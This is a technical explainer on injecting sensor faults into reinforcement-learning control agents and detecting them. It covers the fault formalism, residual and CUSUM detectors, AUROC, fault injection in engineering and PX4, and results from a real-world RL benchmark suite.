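# Injecting sensor faults into classic control and MuJoCo agents

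## What a sensor fault means for a trained control agent

In sensor fault injection, engineers test a control system by corrupting a sensor's readings and observing what happens. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, apply the method to agents that control simulated bodies, such as a cart with a pole on it, a lander, or a running robot. They let a trained agent run normally, corrupt its readings partway through, and check whether a monitoring program detects the change. Benchmarks that switch a fault on mid-episode have existed since 2021.

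An agent that detects a fault can stop acting on bad data. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, list deferring, intervening and reverting to a safe controller as possible responses. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an autonomous car that parks at the side of the road. The agent can also hand control to a human or a stronger program. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, study how an agent can learn when to ask for such help, given that each request carries a penalty.

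### The control loop

In CartPole, the simplest of the standard test bodies, the agent pushes a cart along a frictionless track to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation for the version in the Gymnasium library, lists four numbers that the agent receives at each time step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Together they form one reading (papers usually call it an "observation"), and each number is a channel. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force.

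The agent receives a reading and picks a push. The simulator applies the push, moves the cart and pole forward by 0.02 seconds according to the equations of motion, and returns a new reading and a reward of 1. This loop repeats until the run ends. Each pass through the loop is a time step, and each run is an episode. Every episode starts with all four numbers in the reading between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so the best possible score is 500.

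The policy is the rule that turns a reading into an action, and in this line of work it is a neural network. The agent gradually improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, as Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* explains, so nobody has to write down the right push for each situation. The policy receives only the four numbers as information about the cart. If the angle channel reads zero, the policy picks the push that suits an upright pole, whatever the pole's actual angle.

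Three other bodies recur in the fault experiments:

- Acrobot is a chain of two links that hangs from a fixed point, and the agent has to swing its free end above a target height by applying one of three torques at the middle joint. Farama Foundation's *Acrobot* lists six readings: the cosine and sine of each joint angle, and two angular velocities.
- LunarLander is a small spacecraft with four actions (do nothing, or fire one of three engines). Its eight readings, according to Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, are two coordinates, two velocities, the tilt, the angular velocity, and two flags that show whether each leg touches the ground.
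- HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional running robot, and the agent sets the torque at six joints. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* lists 17 readings, of which eight are positions and angles and nine are velocities.

MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) computes HalfCheetah's motion. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview*, it is a general-purpose physics engine that the company acquired in October 2021 and released as open source in May 2022.

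These lists contain a lot of redundant information, and a fault can make it inconsistent. In Acrobot, the squares of the cosine and sine of a joint's angle always add up to 1, so zeroing one gives an impossible pair of values unless the other is 1 or −1. HalfCheetah's forward speed has no such counterpart, because the default settings leave the forward position out of the reading. In LunarLander, the leg flags are zero while the craft is in the air, so zeroing them has no effect until touchdown.

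Researchers freeze the policy before any fault test, so the agent cannot learn to compensate for the fault. For LunarLander, Mittag and colleagues trained one network for 210,000 steps, then used the same saved copy in every clean and faulty run.

### The fault as a formula

Let $s_t$ be the simulator's true state at step $t$, in the form in which healthy sensors would report it, and let $o_t$ be the reading that the agent actually receives. The onset $t^*$ is the step at which the fault begins. Then

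$$o_t = \begin{cases} s_t & \text{for } t < t^* \\ f_\sigma(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_t) & \text{for } t \ge t^* \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the corrupting function, which may include random draws, and $\sigma$ is the severity, the number that sets how strong the fault is. The unit of severity depends on the fault. It can be the spread of the noise, the probability that a channel drops to zero, or the length of a delay. Even within one fault the same number can mean different things for different bodies: a delay of ten steps is 0.2 seconds in CartPole and 0.5 seconds in HalfCheetah.

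An agent with policy $\pi$ picks its action from the corrupted sensor reading, $a_t = \pi(o_t)$, while the simulator computes the next state from the true state $s_t$ and that action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) uses the same setup, but with an adversary that chooses the corruption to do harm. In that paper, the corrupted reading depends only on the current state. Frozen and delayed readings also depend on past states, so the formula above includes every state from $s_0$ to $s_t$.

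Four faults are common. Noise adds a random number to the true value at each step. A zeroed channel, also called "shutdown" or "dropout", reads zero whatever the true value is, either permanently or at random steps. A frozen or "stuck" channel repeats its last reading from before the fault began. A delayed channel reports the true value a fixed number of steps late.

The table shows each fault applied to CartPole's pole angle, in degrees, from step 5. The true angles follow from the equations and constants in OCaml's *package fehu*, a port of Gymnasium's CartPole. The pole starts 0.05 radians off upright, swinging back at 0.5 radians per second. The cart receives alternating pushes, left first. The noise values are arbitrary.

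| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True angle | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Noise | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Zeroed | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Frozen | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Delayed by 2 steps | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

All of these values, especially zero, are ordinary for a pole that is allowed to lean up to 12 degrees. A reader could not identify the broken sensor from a single column and would need the sequence or the other three channels.

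### Sensor faults and dynamics changes

A sensor fault changes the readings an agent receives but not the physics of the simulated body. A dynamics change, such as stronger gravity, wind or a sticking motor, alters the physics or how the body executes actions. LunarLander, for example, has settings for gravity and wind. Turning on the wind changes how the craft moves after each engine burst, but its sensor readings stay accurate.

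Nasvytis and colleagues formalized this distinction in 2024. They defined a "sensory" anomaly as one that changes the agent's observations but not the underlying dynamics. A "semantic" anomaly changes the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. They adapted the terms from work on classifiers, where "semantic" refers to data labels. Reinforcement learning has no such labels, so "sensor fault" and "dynamics change" are probably clearer names.

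Code that simulates a sensor fault can differ only slightly from code that changes the body's actual state, as two of the test environments show. One adds random numbers to the state after the physics step, before the agent receives it, which imitates a failing sensor. The other adds them before the physics step, so the body actually ends up somewhere else.

CartPole's four observed numbers normally contain everything that matters for the next step, which is the assumption behind a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such tasks. When a fault makes a channel such as pole angle read zero, this assumption may no longer hold, because the same reading now fits many angles. The task then becomes partially observable, although its physics is unchanged, and the policy was never trained for that.

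### What a detector receives and returns

A detector is a program that researchers fit to clean runs and then use to score new ones. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, it receives a run's readings, actions, rewards, and a marker for the end of the episode, and it returns one anomaly score per time step, with higher scores meaning more suspicious steps. It has no access to the simulator, so it cannot compare the reading with the true state.

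Many detectors use residuals, which are the differences between readings and a model's predictions of them. For example, the CartPole simulator calculates each new angle by adding 0.02 seconds' worth of angular velocity to the old one. At step 4 in the table, the angle is 1.5 degrees and the angular velocity gives a change of −0.2 degrees, so the prediction for step 5 is 1.3 degrees. If the angle channel drops to zero at step 5, the residual is −1.3 degrees.

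One step later, the same model starts from the false zero. It adds the −0.5 that the healthy velocity channel implies and predicts −0.5. The sensor reads zero again, so the residual is only 0.5. The sensor fault hasn't changed, but the score has fallen by more than half because the fault has also corrupted the model's input.

Turning scores into an alarm requires a threshold. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) set it for most of their detectors at the 95th percentile of scores from separate clean runs, so about one clean step in twenty exceeds it.

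### AUROC by hand

Most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. Hanley and McNeil (1982) showed in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that, for medical images, this area equals the probability that a random diseased case is rated more suspicious than a random healthy one. For sensor faults, it is the probability that a random faulty step scores higher than a random clean step. The AUROC is the average over all pairs of one faulty and one clean step, where a pair counts as 1 if the faulty step scores higher, 0.5 if the scores tie and 0 if it scores lower.

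Suppose three clean steps score 1, 2 and 4, and three faulty steps score 3, 4 and 7. That makes nine pairs.

| Faulty score | against 1 | against 2 | against 4 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 2.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The points add up to 7.5, and 7.5 / 9 ≈ 0.83. A random detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0. Only the order of the scores matters, so the result would be the same if the 7 were 700.

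Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, label every step of an episode as before or after the fault's onset, compute the AUROC for that episode, and average over all episodes. This average favours detectors whose scores stay high throughout the fault, but an operator may need only an early alarm. In a 500-step run with the onset at step 166, as in *OOD-RL-Bench*, the fault covers 334 steps. A detector that scored the first of these above every clean step and guessed from then on would have an AUROC of about 0.50, even though that one high score might have been enough to stop the agent in time. Nasvytis and colleagues also report how many steps pass before an alarm, reasoning that an AUROC provides no rule for when to raise one.

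### Live injection and injection into the record

Researchers can apply the fault formula during a run or after it. Live injection corrupts the readings while the agent acts on them, so the fault changes the agent's behaviour and therefore where the body goes. Danesh and Fern use this method. Injection into the record corrupts the stored readings of a completed clean run and leaves the actions unchanged. Mittag and colleagues inject sensor faults this way and call it "post-hoc" injection, as opposed to "online".

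Live injection and injection into the record can give completely different results. Suppose all four CartPole channels freeze at their step-4 values in the run from the table, and the policy always gives the same action for the same reading. At step 4 the agent pushed right. Under live injection it therefore pushes right at every later step, and by the same equations the pole passes 12 degrees at step 13, eight steps or 0.16 simulated seconds after the onset, which ends the episode. With injection into the record, the pole never falls, and the stored run continues with four constant columns next to alternating pushes. This policy could not have produced those pushes if the sensor had really been frozen.

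A crash of that kind is trivial to detect, so Danesh and Fern pick faults that don't cause one. Crashes are less of a problem in HalfCheetah, where episodes run for 1000 steps however badly the robot moves.

Injecting a sensor fault into the record leaves the original run available for an exact, step-by-step comparison. A stuck motor or altered gravity cannot be injected this way because, as Mittag and colleagues point out, the stored states would no longer follow from the actions the body executed.

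## Fault injection in engineering before reinforcement learning

A system built to survive faults contains parts that do nothing until a fault occurs, such as a check on a sensor's range or a switch to a spare computer. These parts rarely run in normal operation, so a mistake in them can stay hidden for years. Engineers therefore cause faults on purpose to test whether the system detects them and recovers.

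Waiting for real faults is slow and gives poor evidence. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer point out in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (1997) that crashes are destructive and that an error can go unnoticed for a long time before a crash, which makes the cause hard to find. With an injected fault, engineers know when and where it started. However, they don't learn how often real faults occur, so they cannot derive a mean time between failures from injection alone.

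*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) distinguishes two uses of fault injection. Engineers can use it to find and fix design mistakes in the fault-handling parts of a system, or to estimate how well those parts will work in service, for example what fraction of faults they will catch.

### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), give separate meanings to three words that everyday English mixes up:

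- A failure is an event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service.
- An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

A cracked solder joint in a drone's gyroscope, the sensor that measures how fast the drone rotates, is a fault. It can put a wrong rotation rate in the flight computer's memory, which is an error, and the error can make the drone tip over, which is a failure. A fault is dormant as long as it causes no error. In LunarLander, a fault that sets the leg-contact flags to zero is dormant until touchdown, because the flags are already zero in flight. An error doesn't always cause a failure. The computer may overwrite it before using it, or redundancy, planned or not, may compensate for it. Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent if no message or signal reveals it.

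Whether an event is a failure or a fault depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A gyroscope that puts out a wrong rate has failed, but for the flight computer that receives the rate, the same event is an external fault. A corrupted reading is likewise an external fault for a trained agent, whatever went wrong inside the sensor, so an injector can overwrite the reading without reproducing the physical defect.

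### The four parts of an injection campaign

Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, proposed injecting faults physically into a prototype made of both hardware and software. The 1993 paper describes such a campaign by four sets, whose initials spell FARM:

- Faults (F) are what the engineers inject.
- Activations (A) are the inputs that the system processes during the test. They decide whether a fault becomes active.
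- Readouts (R) are the records of what the system did.
- Measures (M) are the figures that the engineers compute from the other three.

Suppose an engineer wants to test an alarm for the drone's gyroscope. For each test, the engineer draws a fault from F, such as an offset of a certain size, and a flight from A, such as a turn in wind. Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing both at random from what the system will probably encounter in service, to avoid biased estimates. The engineer then starts the flight, injects the fault and records for a fixed period whether the fault produces an error, whether the system signals it, and whether the drone keeps flying properly. The time from injection to error is the fault's dormancy, and the time from error to alarm is the detection latency.

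The main measure is coverage, the probability that the alarm comes within time $t$ of the injection. If $T_p$ is the time of the alarm, $n$ the number of experiments and $N(t)$ the number with an alarm by time $t$, then

$$C(t) = P(T_p \le t), \qquad \hat C(t) = \frac{N(t)}{n}$$

Suppose the engineer runs 200 experiments and records each for ten seconds. In 20 of them the fault stays dormant, and in 153 of the other 180 the alarm goes off. Coverage is then 153/200 ≈ 0.77 of the injected faults, or 153/180 = 0.85 of the faults that caused an error. Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a report that gives only one should state which it is.

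The 27 silent runs are ambiguous because the alarm might have come after the recording stopped at ten seconds. Stopping the recording therefore biases the coverage estimate downwards. It also biases the average detection time downwards, which makes detection look faster. If the 153 alarms took 2 seconds on average, the estimate is 2 seconds, but counting each silent run as ten seconds gives 3.2. Arlat and colleagues use the average over detected cases and acknowledge that it is optimistic.

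A run with no alarm and no failure is also hard to interpret. The error may still be latent, or a mechanism the engineers did not observe may have removed it.

### Hardware, software and simulation

Engineers can inject a fault into a physical machine, the software running on it, or a simulation. Hsueh and colleagues compare these methods by cost and by where each can inject faults.

With hardware injection, engineers disturb the circuit itself. They can force a voltage onto a chip's pins through probes or a special socket. Messaline, a tool from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, did this at up to 32 points at once, and its developers used it on a computerized railway control system. Engineers can also expose a chip to heavy-ion radiation, which flips bits inside it, though they cannot control exactly when or where. FIST, a Swedish tool, irradiated one processor while a second ran the same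 work as a reference.

Software injection needs no special equipment. A program triggered by a timer or a particular event overwrites values in memory or registers while the system runs. This method cannot inject faults into parts of the machine that software can't access, its timing is coarse, and the extra code can disturb the system under test. Simulation is the cheapest option and works before any prototype exists, but engineers have to assume how faults are distributed.

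The choice of injection method affects the results, so a coverage figure applies to the method used to measure it. Researchers in Vienna got different kinds of errors when they injected faults into the same fault-tolerant computer, MARS, through its pins, with radiation and with electromagnetic interference. Pin-level injection was better at exercising the detection mechanisms outside the processor, and the other two were better at exercising those in software. *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues, 2003) later compared the three with software injection on MARS.

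It also depends on the workload. In experiments with Ferrari, a software injector from the University of Texas, many faults in system libraries and input/output routines went undetected because the test programs seldom ran that code.

Corrupting a sensor's reading in a simulator combines two of these approaches. The body and its physics are simulated, and a program overwrites the reading at run time.

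### The catalogue of sensor faults

Eight faults cover most of what can go wrong with a single number from a sensor. In the formulas, $s_t$ is the healthy reading of one channel, $o_t$ is the reading received, and $t^*$ is the onset of the fault. The last two columns show a channel whose healthy value rises by 1 per step, from 10 at the onset to 15 after five steps.

| Fault | Reading from the onset | Setting | At onset | 5 steps later |
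|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | $o_t = s_t + b$ | $b = 2$ | 12 | 17 |
| Drift | $o_t = s_t + d\,(t - t^*)$ | $d = 0.5$ | 10 | 17.5 |
| Gain error | $o_t = k\,s_t$ | $k = 1.2$ | 12 | 18 |
| Excess noise | $o_t = s_t + \varepsilon_t$, with $\varepsilon_t$ random | within ±3 | 7 to 13 | 12 to 18 |
| Stuck in range | $o_t = s_{t^*-1}$ | none | 9 | 9 |
| Stuck at an extreme | $o_t = s_{\max}$ or $s_{\min}$ | limit 100 | 100 | 100 |
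| Loss of signal | no reading | none | – | – |
| Delay | $o_t = s_{t-\ell}$ | $\ell = 3$ | 7 | 12 |

The formulas suggest which faults are easy to detect. A range check finds a channel stuck at its limit, provided healthy values stay away from that limit, and a timer finds a lost signal. Drift starts at zero, so it can't be detected at onset. A gain error has no effect when the true value is zero, and a delay has no effect when the true value is constant. A stuck channel is harmless as long as the quantity it measures doesn't change.

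MAVLink, a message protocol for drones, defines a similar list of failure types for testing. Docs.rs' *Enum mavlink::avssuas::FailureType* includes units that are stuck, report garbage, are consistently wrong, report too slowly, report late or work only some of the time. It has no separate entry for a gain error or drift, which would presumably count as "wrong". Slow and intermittent reporting are missing from the table above, but both can be built from its rows. If the receiving software holds the last value, a slow sensor is stuck between updates, and an intermittent sensor loses its signal repeatedly.

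Loss of signal needs the most interpretation, because a program that expects a number has to replace the missing reading. It might insert zero, repeat the last value or switch to another sensor. The zeroed channel in agent benchmarks corresponds to the first option.

### PX4's failure command

PX4 is an open-source autopilot for drones, and it has a built-in command for injecting faults. According to PX4's *System Failure Injection*, the command works in simulation and on real aircraft. It is off by default, and a tester has to enable it with the parameter `SYS_FAILURE_EN`. The command then takes a component, a failure type and optionally the number of the affected unit:

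`failure gyro drift -i 1`

From then on, the first gyroscope reports a rotation rate with a growing error on all three axes. A second parameter, `SYS_FAIL_G_DRIFT`, sets how fast the error grows. If it grows by 0.01 radians per second every second, it reaches 0.1 radians per second after ten seconds. An autopilot that estimated the drone's angle only by adding up these rates would by then be off by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The command `failure gyro ok` ends the fault. A pilot can also assign the fault to a switch on the remote control and trigger it in flight. In all these cases the injection is live, because the autopilot flies on the corrupted readings.

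In the FARM scheme, the command and its parameters specify the fault, and the flight plan supplies the activation. The tester still has to choose the readouts, such as the flight log, and the measures, such as the time until the autopilot switches to an emergency procedure.

The unit number matters because PX4 can run several copies of its navigation filter, the program that combines the sensors into one estimate of position and attitude, and give each copy a different combination of sensors. According to PX4's documentation, comparing the copies' internal consistency lets the autopilot detect sudden offsets, saturated sensors and stuck data, and pick the best combination. With `-i 1` and a second gyroscope on board, a healthy combination remains, but without a unit number the command affects every gyroscope and leaves no healthy combination. Avižienis and colleagues call failures caused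 by such similar errors common-mode failures.

The names of the failure types do not reliably describe their effects. "Wrong" adds a constant offset to a gyroscope's readings. For the electronic speed controllers that drive the motors, it applies a gain error, reporting voltage and current at 10% of their real values and motor speed at ten times its real value. For the battery, it reports a charge just below a warning threshold, which tests the emergency procedure directly. For GPS, it changes the reported fix quality and jamming status but not the position. The general description defines "garbage" as random numbers, but a gyroscope reports its true value plus uniform noise. When a camera-based position sensor is "stuck", PX4 keeps sending the last good value with fresh timestamps, so a timeout that checks for missing data would not be triggered.

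Some of the listed faults also have no effect. The command's syntax includes "delayed", "slow" and "intermittent", but PX4's documentation lists no component for which they currently work. Coverage has improved since version 1.14, when the documentation warned that many fault types were not broadly implemented and there was no drift fault. PX4 rejects a combination that no part of the system implements, but it accepts one that works only in some other environment. On real hardware, for example, it accepts `failure airspeed off`, but the airspeed sensor keeps working. A tester who checked only whether the aircraft kept flying would wrongly conclude that the autopilot had tolerated the fault. The readouts therefore have to include the channel that the fault is meant to corrupt.

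### Residuals from a physical model

The simplest way to check a sensor is to install a second one and compare their readings. Analytical redundancy replaces the second sensor with equations that relate the readings of the sensors already on board. In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (1984), Chow and Willsky divide detection into two stages, computing residuals and then deciding from them whether something has failed. They argue that a detector's robustness comes from the design of the first stage.

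A companion paper by Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, gives the general recipe for a linear system. In this report's symbols, with $x_t$ as the body's state and $a_t$ as the action,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B a_t, \qquad o_t = C x_t$$

One looks for weights $w_0, \dots, w_p$ that cancel the unknown state over a window of $p+1$ readings, which means $\sum_i w_i^\top C A^i = 0$. The residual is then

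$$r_t = \sum_{i=0}^{p} w_i^\top \Big[ o_{t-p+i} - \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} C A^{i-j-1} B\, a_{t-p+j} \Big]$$

The inner sum removes the effect of the actions. With an exact model and healthy, noise-free sensors, $r_t$ is zero at every step, whatever the body is doing. Chow and colleagues also solve the equation for one sensor's current value, which gives a "synthetic measurement" to compare with the real one.

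Consider a vehicle on a straight track that reports its position and speed once a second. Two residuals follow from the recipe with $p = 1$:

$$r^{\text{pos}}_t = o^{\text{pos}}_t - o^{\text{pos}}_{t-1} - o^{\text{speed}}_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{2} a_{t-1}$$

$$r^{\text{speed}}_t = o^{\text{speed}}_t - o^{\text{speed}}_{t-1} - a_{t-1}$$

In this example, the vehicle rolls from position 0 at a steady 2 metres per second, and a fault begins at step 3.

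| Fault from step 3 | Residual | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reads 1 too high | position | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| | speed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position reads 1 too high | position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position stuck at 4 | position | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| | speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern helps identify the broken sensor and shows why some faults are visible only briefly. The speed residual compares the speed sensor's reading with its own earlier reading. An offset in the speed sensor shifts both readings equally after the first step, so the residual jumps once and returns to zero. The position residual compares the speed sensor with a different, healthy sensor, so it stays at −1 for as long as the offset lasts. No other sensor on board measures absolute position, so an offset in the position sensor shows up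 for only one step. If the vehicle were standing still, a stuck position sensor would leave both residuals at zero.

Real models are never exact. If friction slows the vehicle from 2 to 1.9 metres per second in one second and the model leaves friction out, the speed residual is −0.1 and the position residual is −0.05 even when the sensors are healthy. Faults smaller than this are hard to tell from modelling error. Chow and colleagues handle this by listing several plausible versions of the model and choosing the weights that keep the residual as small as possible across all of them. Their method, a singular value decomposition, ranks the possible residuals from most to least robust. They add that a low-ranked residual may still be worth keeping if it reacts very strongly to one fault.

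Chow and colleagues generalized an idea already used in flight. They trace their approach to sensor checks on the F-8 digital fly-by-wire aircraft, where engineers had broken the aircraft's equations into separate relations and judged the reliability of each. Current autopilots still use residuals, under the name "innovations". ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, turns each sensor's innovation into a test ratio. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, the filter uses measurements with a ratio below 1 and rejects those above 1. Good sensors typically stay under 0.3 in flight.

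### Cumulative sums

A fixed limit on each residual misses a fault that is small but persistent. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, illustrates this with ten samples of five measurements each around a mean of 0, followed by ten around a mean of 0.2. The measurements have a standard deviation of 1, so the average of five has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the usual alarm limit of three standard deviations lies at 1.34. A chart of the sample averages therefore misses the shift of 0.2. To detect such small shifts, E. S. Page proposed in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) keeping a running total of the deviations and raising the alarm when the total gets too large.

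A common form of the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + r_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ drains the total while the sensor is healthy, and the zero keeps a long healthy period from building up credit that would hide a later fault. This version catches upward shifts. A second sum with the sign of $r_t$ reversed catches downward ones.

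In the next example, healthy residuals have a standard deviation of 1, and an offset of 1 begins at step 5. The settings are $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

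No single residual comes near a limit of 3, but the sum passes 4 at step 11, the seventh faulty step. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms.

Summing helps only if the fault keeps pushing the residual in one direction. In the vehicle example, the speed offset holds the position residual at −1, so the downward sum grows by 0.5 per step and passes 4 on the ninth step. The speed residual jumps to 1 only once, so its sum rises by 0.5 and falls by the same amount on the next step.

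## 2015 to 2020: noisy, frozen, dropped and delayed readings as a test of robustness

The researchers who first gave learning agents faulty readings measured how much reward an agent could still earn. They ran no detector, whereas engineers use residuals and cumulative sums to raise an alarm.

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, blanked the whole screen of the video game Pong at each step with probability 0.5. They trained two networks on this flickering game, one that received the last ten screens at once and one that received a single screen per step but had a memory layer to carry information forward. On Pong's scale from −21 to 21, the network with memory averaged 12.1 and the other averaged −9.9. Pong was an exception, since memory gave no systematic advantage across ten flickering games, and in Beam Rider the network without it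 scored more than twice as much. When both networks were trained on intact screens and then tested on flickering ones, both lost much of their score, but the network with memory lost less.

### The real-world reinforcement learning suite

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to lists of sensor readings. They named nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems, including delays and malfunctioning sensors, and released code that adds most of them to tasks simulated in MuJoCo. They experimented on four tasks. In cartpole swing-up, the agent receives 5 readings and uses one motor to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The other three are walking tasks for a two-legged walker (18 readings), a quadruped (78) and a humanoid (67).

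The suite includes all four common sensor faults. It simulates "dropped" and "stuck" values by zeroing or freezing a channel for a limited number of steps.

| Fault | Affects | Values tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | every channel at every step | standard deviation 0.1, 0.3, 1.0, 1.3, 2.0, 2.3 |
| Dropped value | single channels | probability 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7; length 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 steps |
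| Stuck value | single channels | same as for dropped values |
| Delay | the whole reading | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 20 steps |

The noise has the same standard deviation in every channel. Cartpole's readings include the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, which stay between −1 and 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 nearly obscures them. The same noise affects the velocity reading of a fast-moving joint much less.

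Unlike a fault test on a finished agent, these experiments exposed the agents to faults from the first episode of training. The faults also had no fixed onset and could occur at any step of any episode. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds each and averaged the reward over the last 100 episodes. A low score therefore means that the agent never learned to do the task well with bad sensors. It doesn't show how a good policy would perform if a sensor broke later.

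### The stuck-value injector

Two settings control a stuck sensor: the probability $p$ that a channel gets stuck, and the number of steps $n$ for which it stays stuck. The suite treats each channel separately. A simple version of the procedure, in which only a working channel can get stuck, looks like this:

```
at the first step of an episode:
    for each channel i:
        reading[i] = true[i]
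        last[i] = true[i]
        left[i] = 0

at every later step:
    for each channel i:
        if left[i] == 0 and random(0, 1) < p:
            left[i] = n
        if left[i] > 0:
            reading[i] = last[i]
            left[i] = left[i] - 1
        else:
            reading[i] = true[i]
            last[i] = true[i]
```

To get a dropped value instead, one replaces `reading[i] = last[i]` with `reading[i] = 0`.

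Here is a run of ten steps on one channel, a joint angle in radians, with $p = 0.05$ and $n = 5$. The true values and the random draws are made up.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Random draw | – | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.02 | – | – | – | – | 0.77 | 0.48 |
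| Stuck reading | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Dropped reading | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

At step 4 the draw falls below 0.05, so the channel repeats its step-3 value of 0.17 through step 8. At step 7 the joint swings back through 0.17, so the stuck reading happens to be correct. Over the five faulty steps, the stuck reading is off by an average of 0.02, compared with 0.18 for the dropped reading.

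The two settings also determine how much of the time a channel is broken. A working channel lasts $(1-p)/p$ steps on average before it gets stuck for $n$ steps, so in the long run the broken share is

$$\frac{n}{n + (1-p)/p} = \frac{np}{np + 1 - p}$$

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues define an easy, a medium and a hard level, with $p$ = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and $n$ = 1, 5 and 10. Under the procedure above, a channel is broken 1%, 21% and 53% of the time. The step from easy to medium multiplies the broken time by about twenty, far more than the step from medium to hard. Tasks with more channels also have more of them stuck at once. On the medium level, about one of cartpole's 5 channels is stuck at any moment, compared with 16 of the quadruped's 78.

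### How much reward the agents lost

On the easy level (noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a delay of three steps), agents facing a single fault came close to their best reward. On the hard level (noise of 1.0, a delay of nine steps), D4PG performed poorly under every sensor fault. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues plot these single-fault results but don't tabulate them. Late readings reduced reward about as much as late actions did, but the agents tolerated rewards that arrived dozens of steps late, except on the humanoid.

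Both stuck and dropped values lowered the final reward significantly, but small amounts of stuck values lowered it less. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues find this notable because the underlying information is the same in both cases. That arguably isn't true for an agent without memory, which acts only on the current reading. A briefly stuck reading is still roughly right, as in the ten-step run, so the agent can use it, whereas the zero that replaces a dropped reading gives no information about where the joint was.

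They do give numbers for all the obstacles combined. The best possible score is 1000.

| Agent | Level | Cartpole | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG | none | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| | easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| | medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| | hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |
| DMPO | none | 859 | 978 | 998 | 788 |
| | easy | 464 | 474 | 568 | 1 |
| | medium | 156 | 65 | 180 | 1 |
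| | hard | 138 | 63 | 145 | 1 |

Combining problems that the agents could handle one at a time cut D4PG's reward by 21% to 89%, even on the easy level. It is unclear how much of this loss is due to the sensors, because the combination also includes altered physics, noisy and delayed actions, delayed rewards and extra channels filled with random numbers.

With up to 100 extra channels and no other change, both agents still reached their best reward on every task except the humanoid, so they had evidently learned which inputs to ignore.

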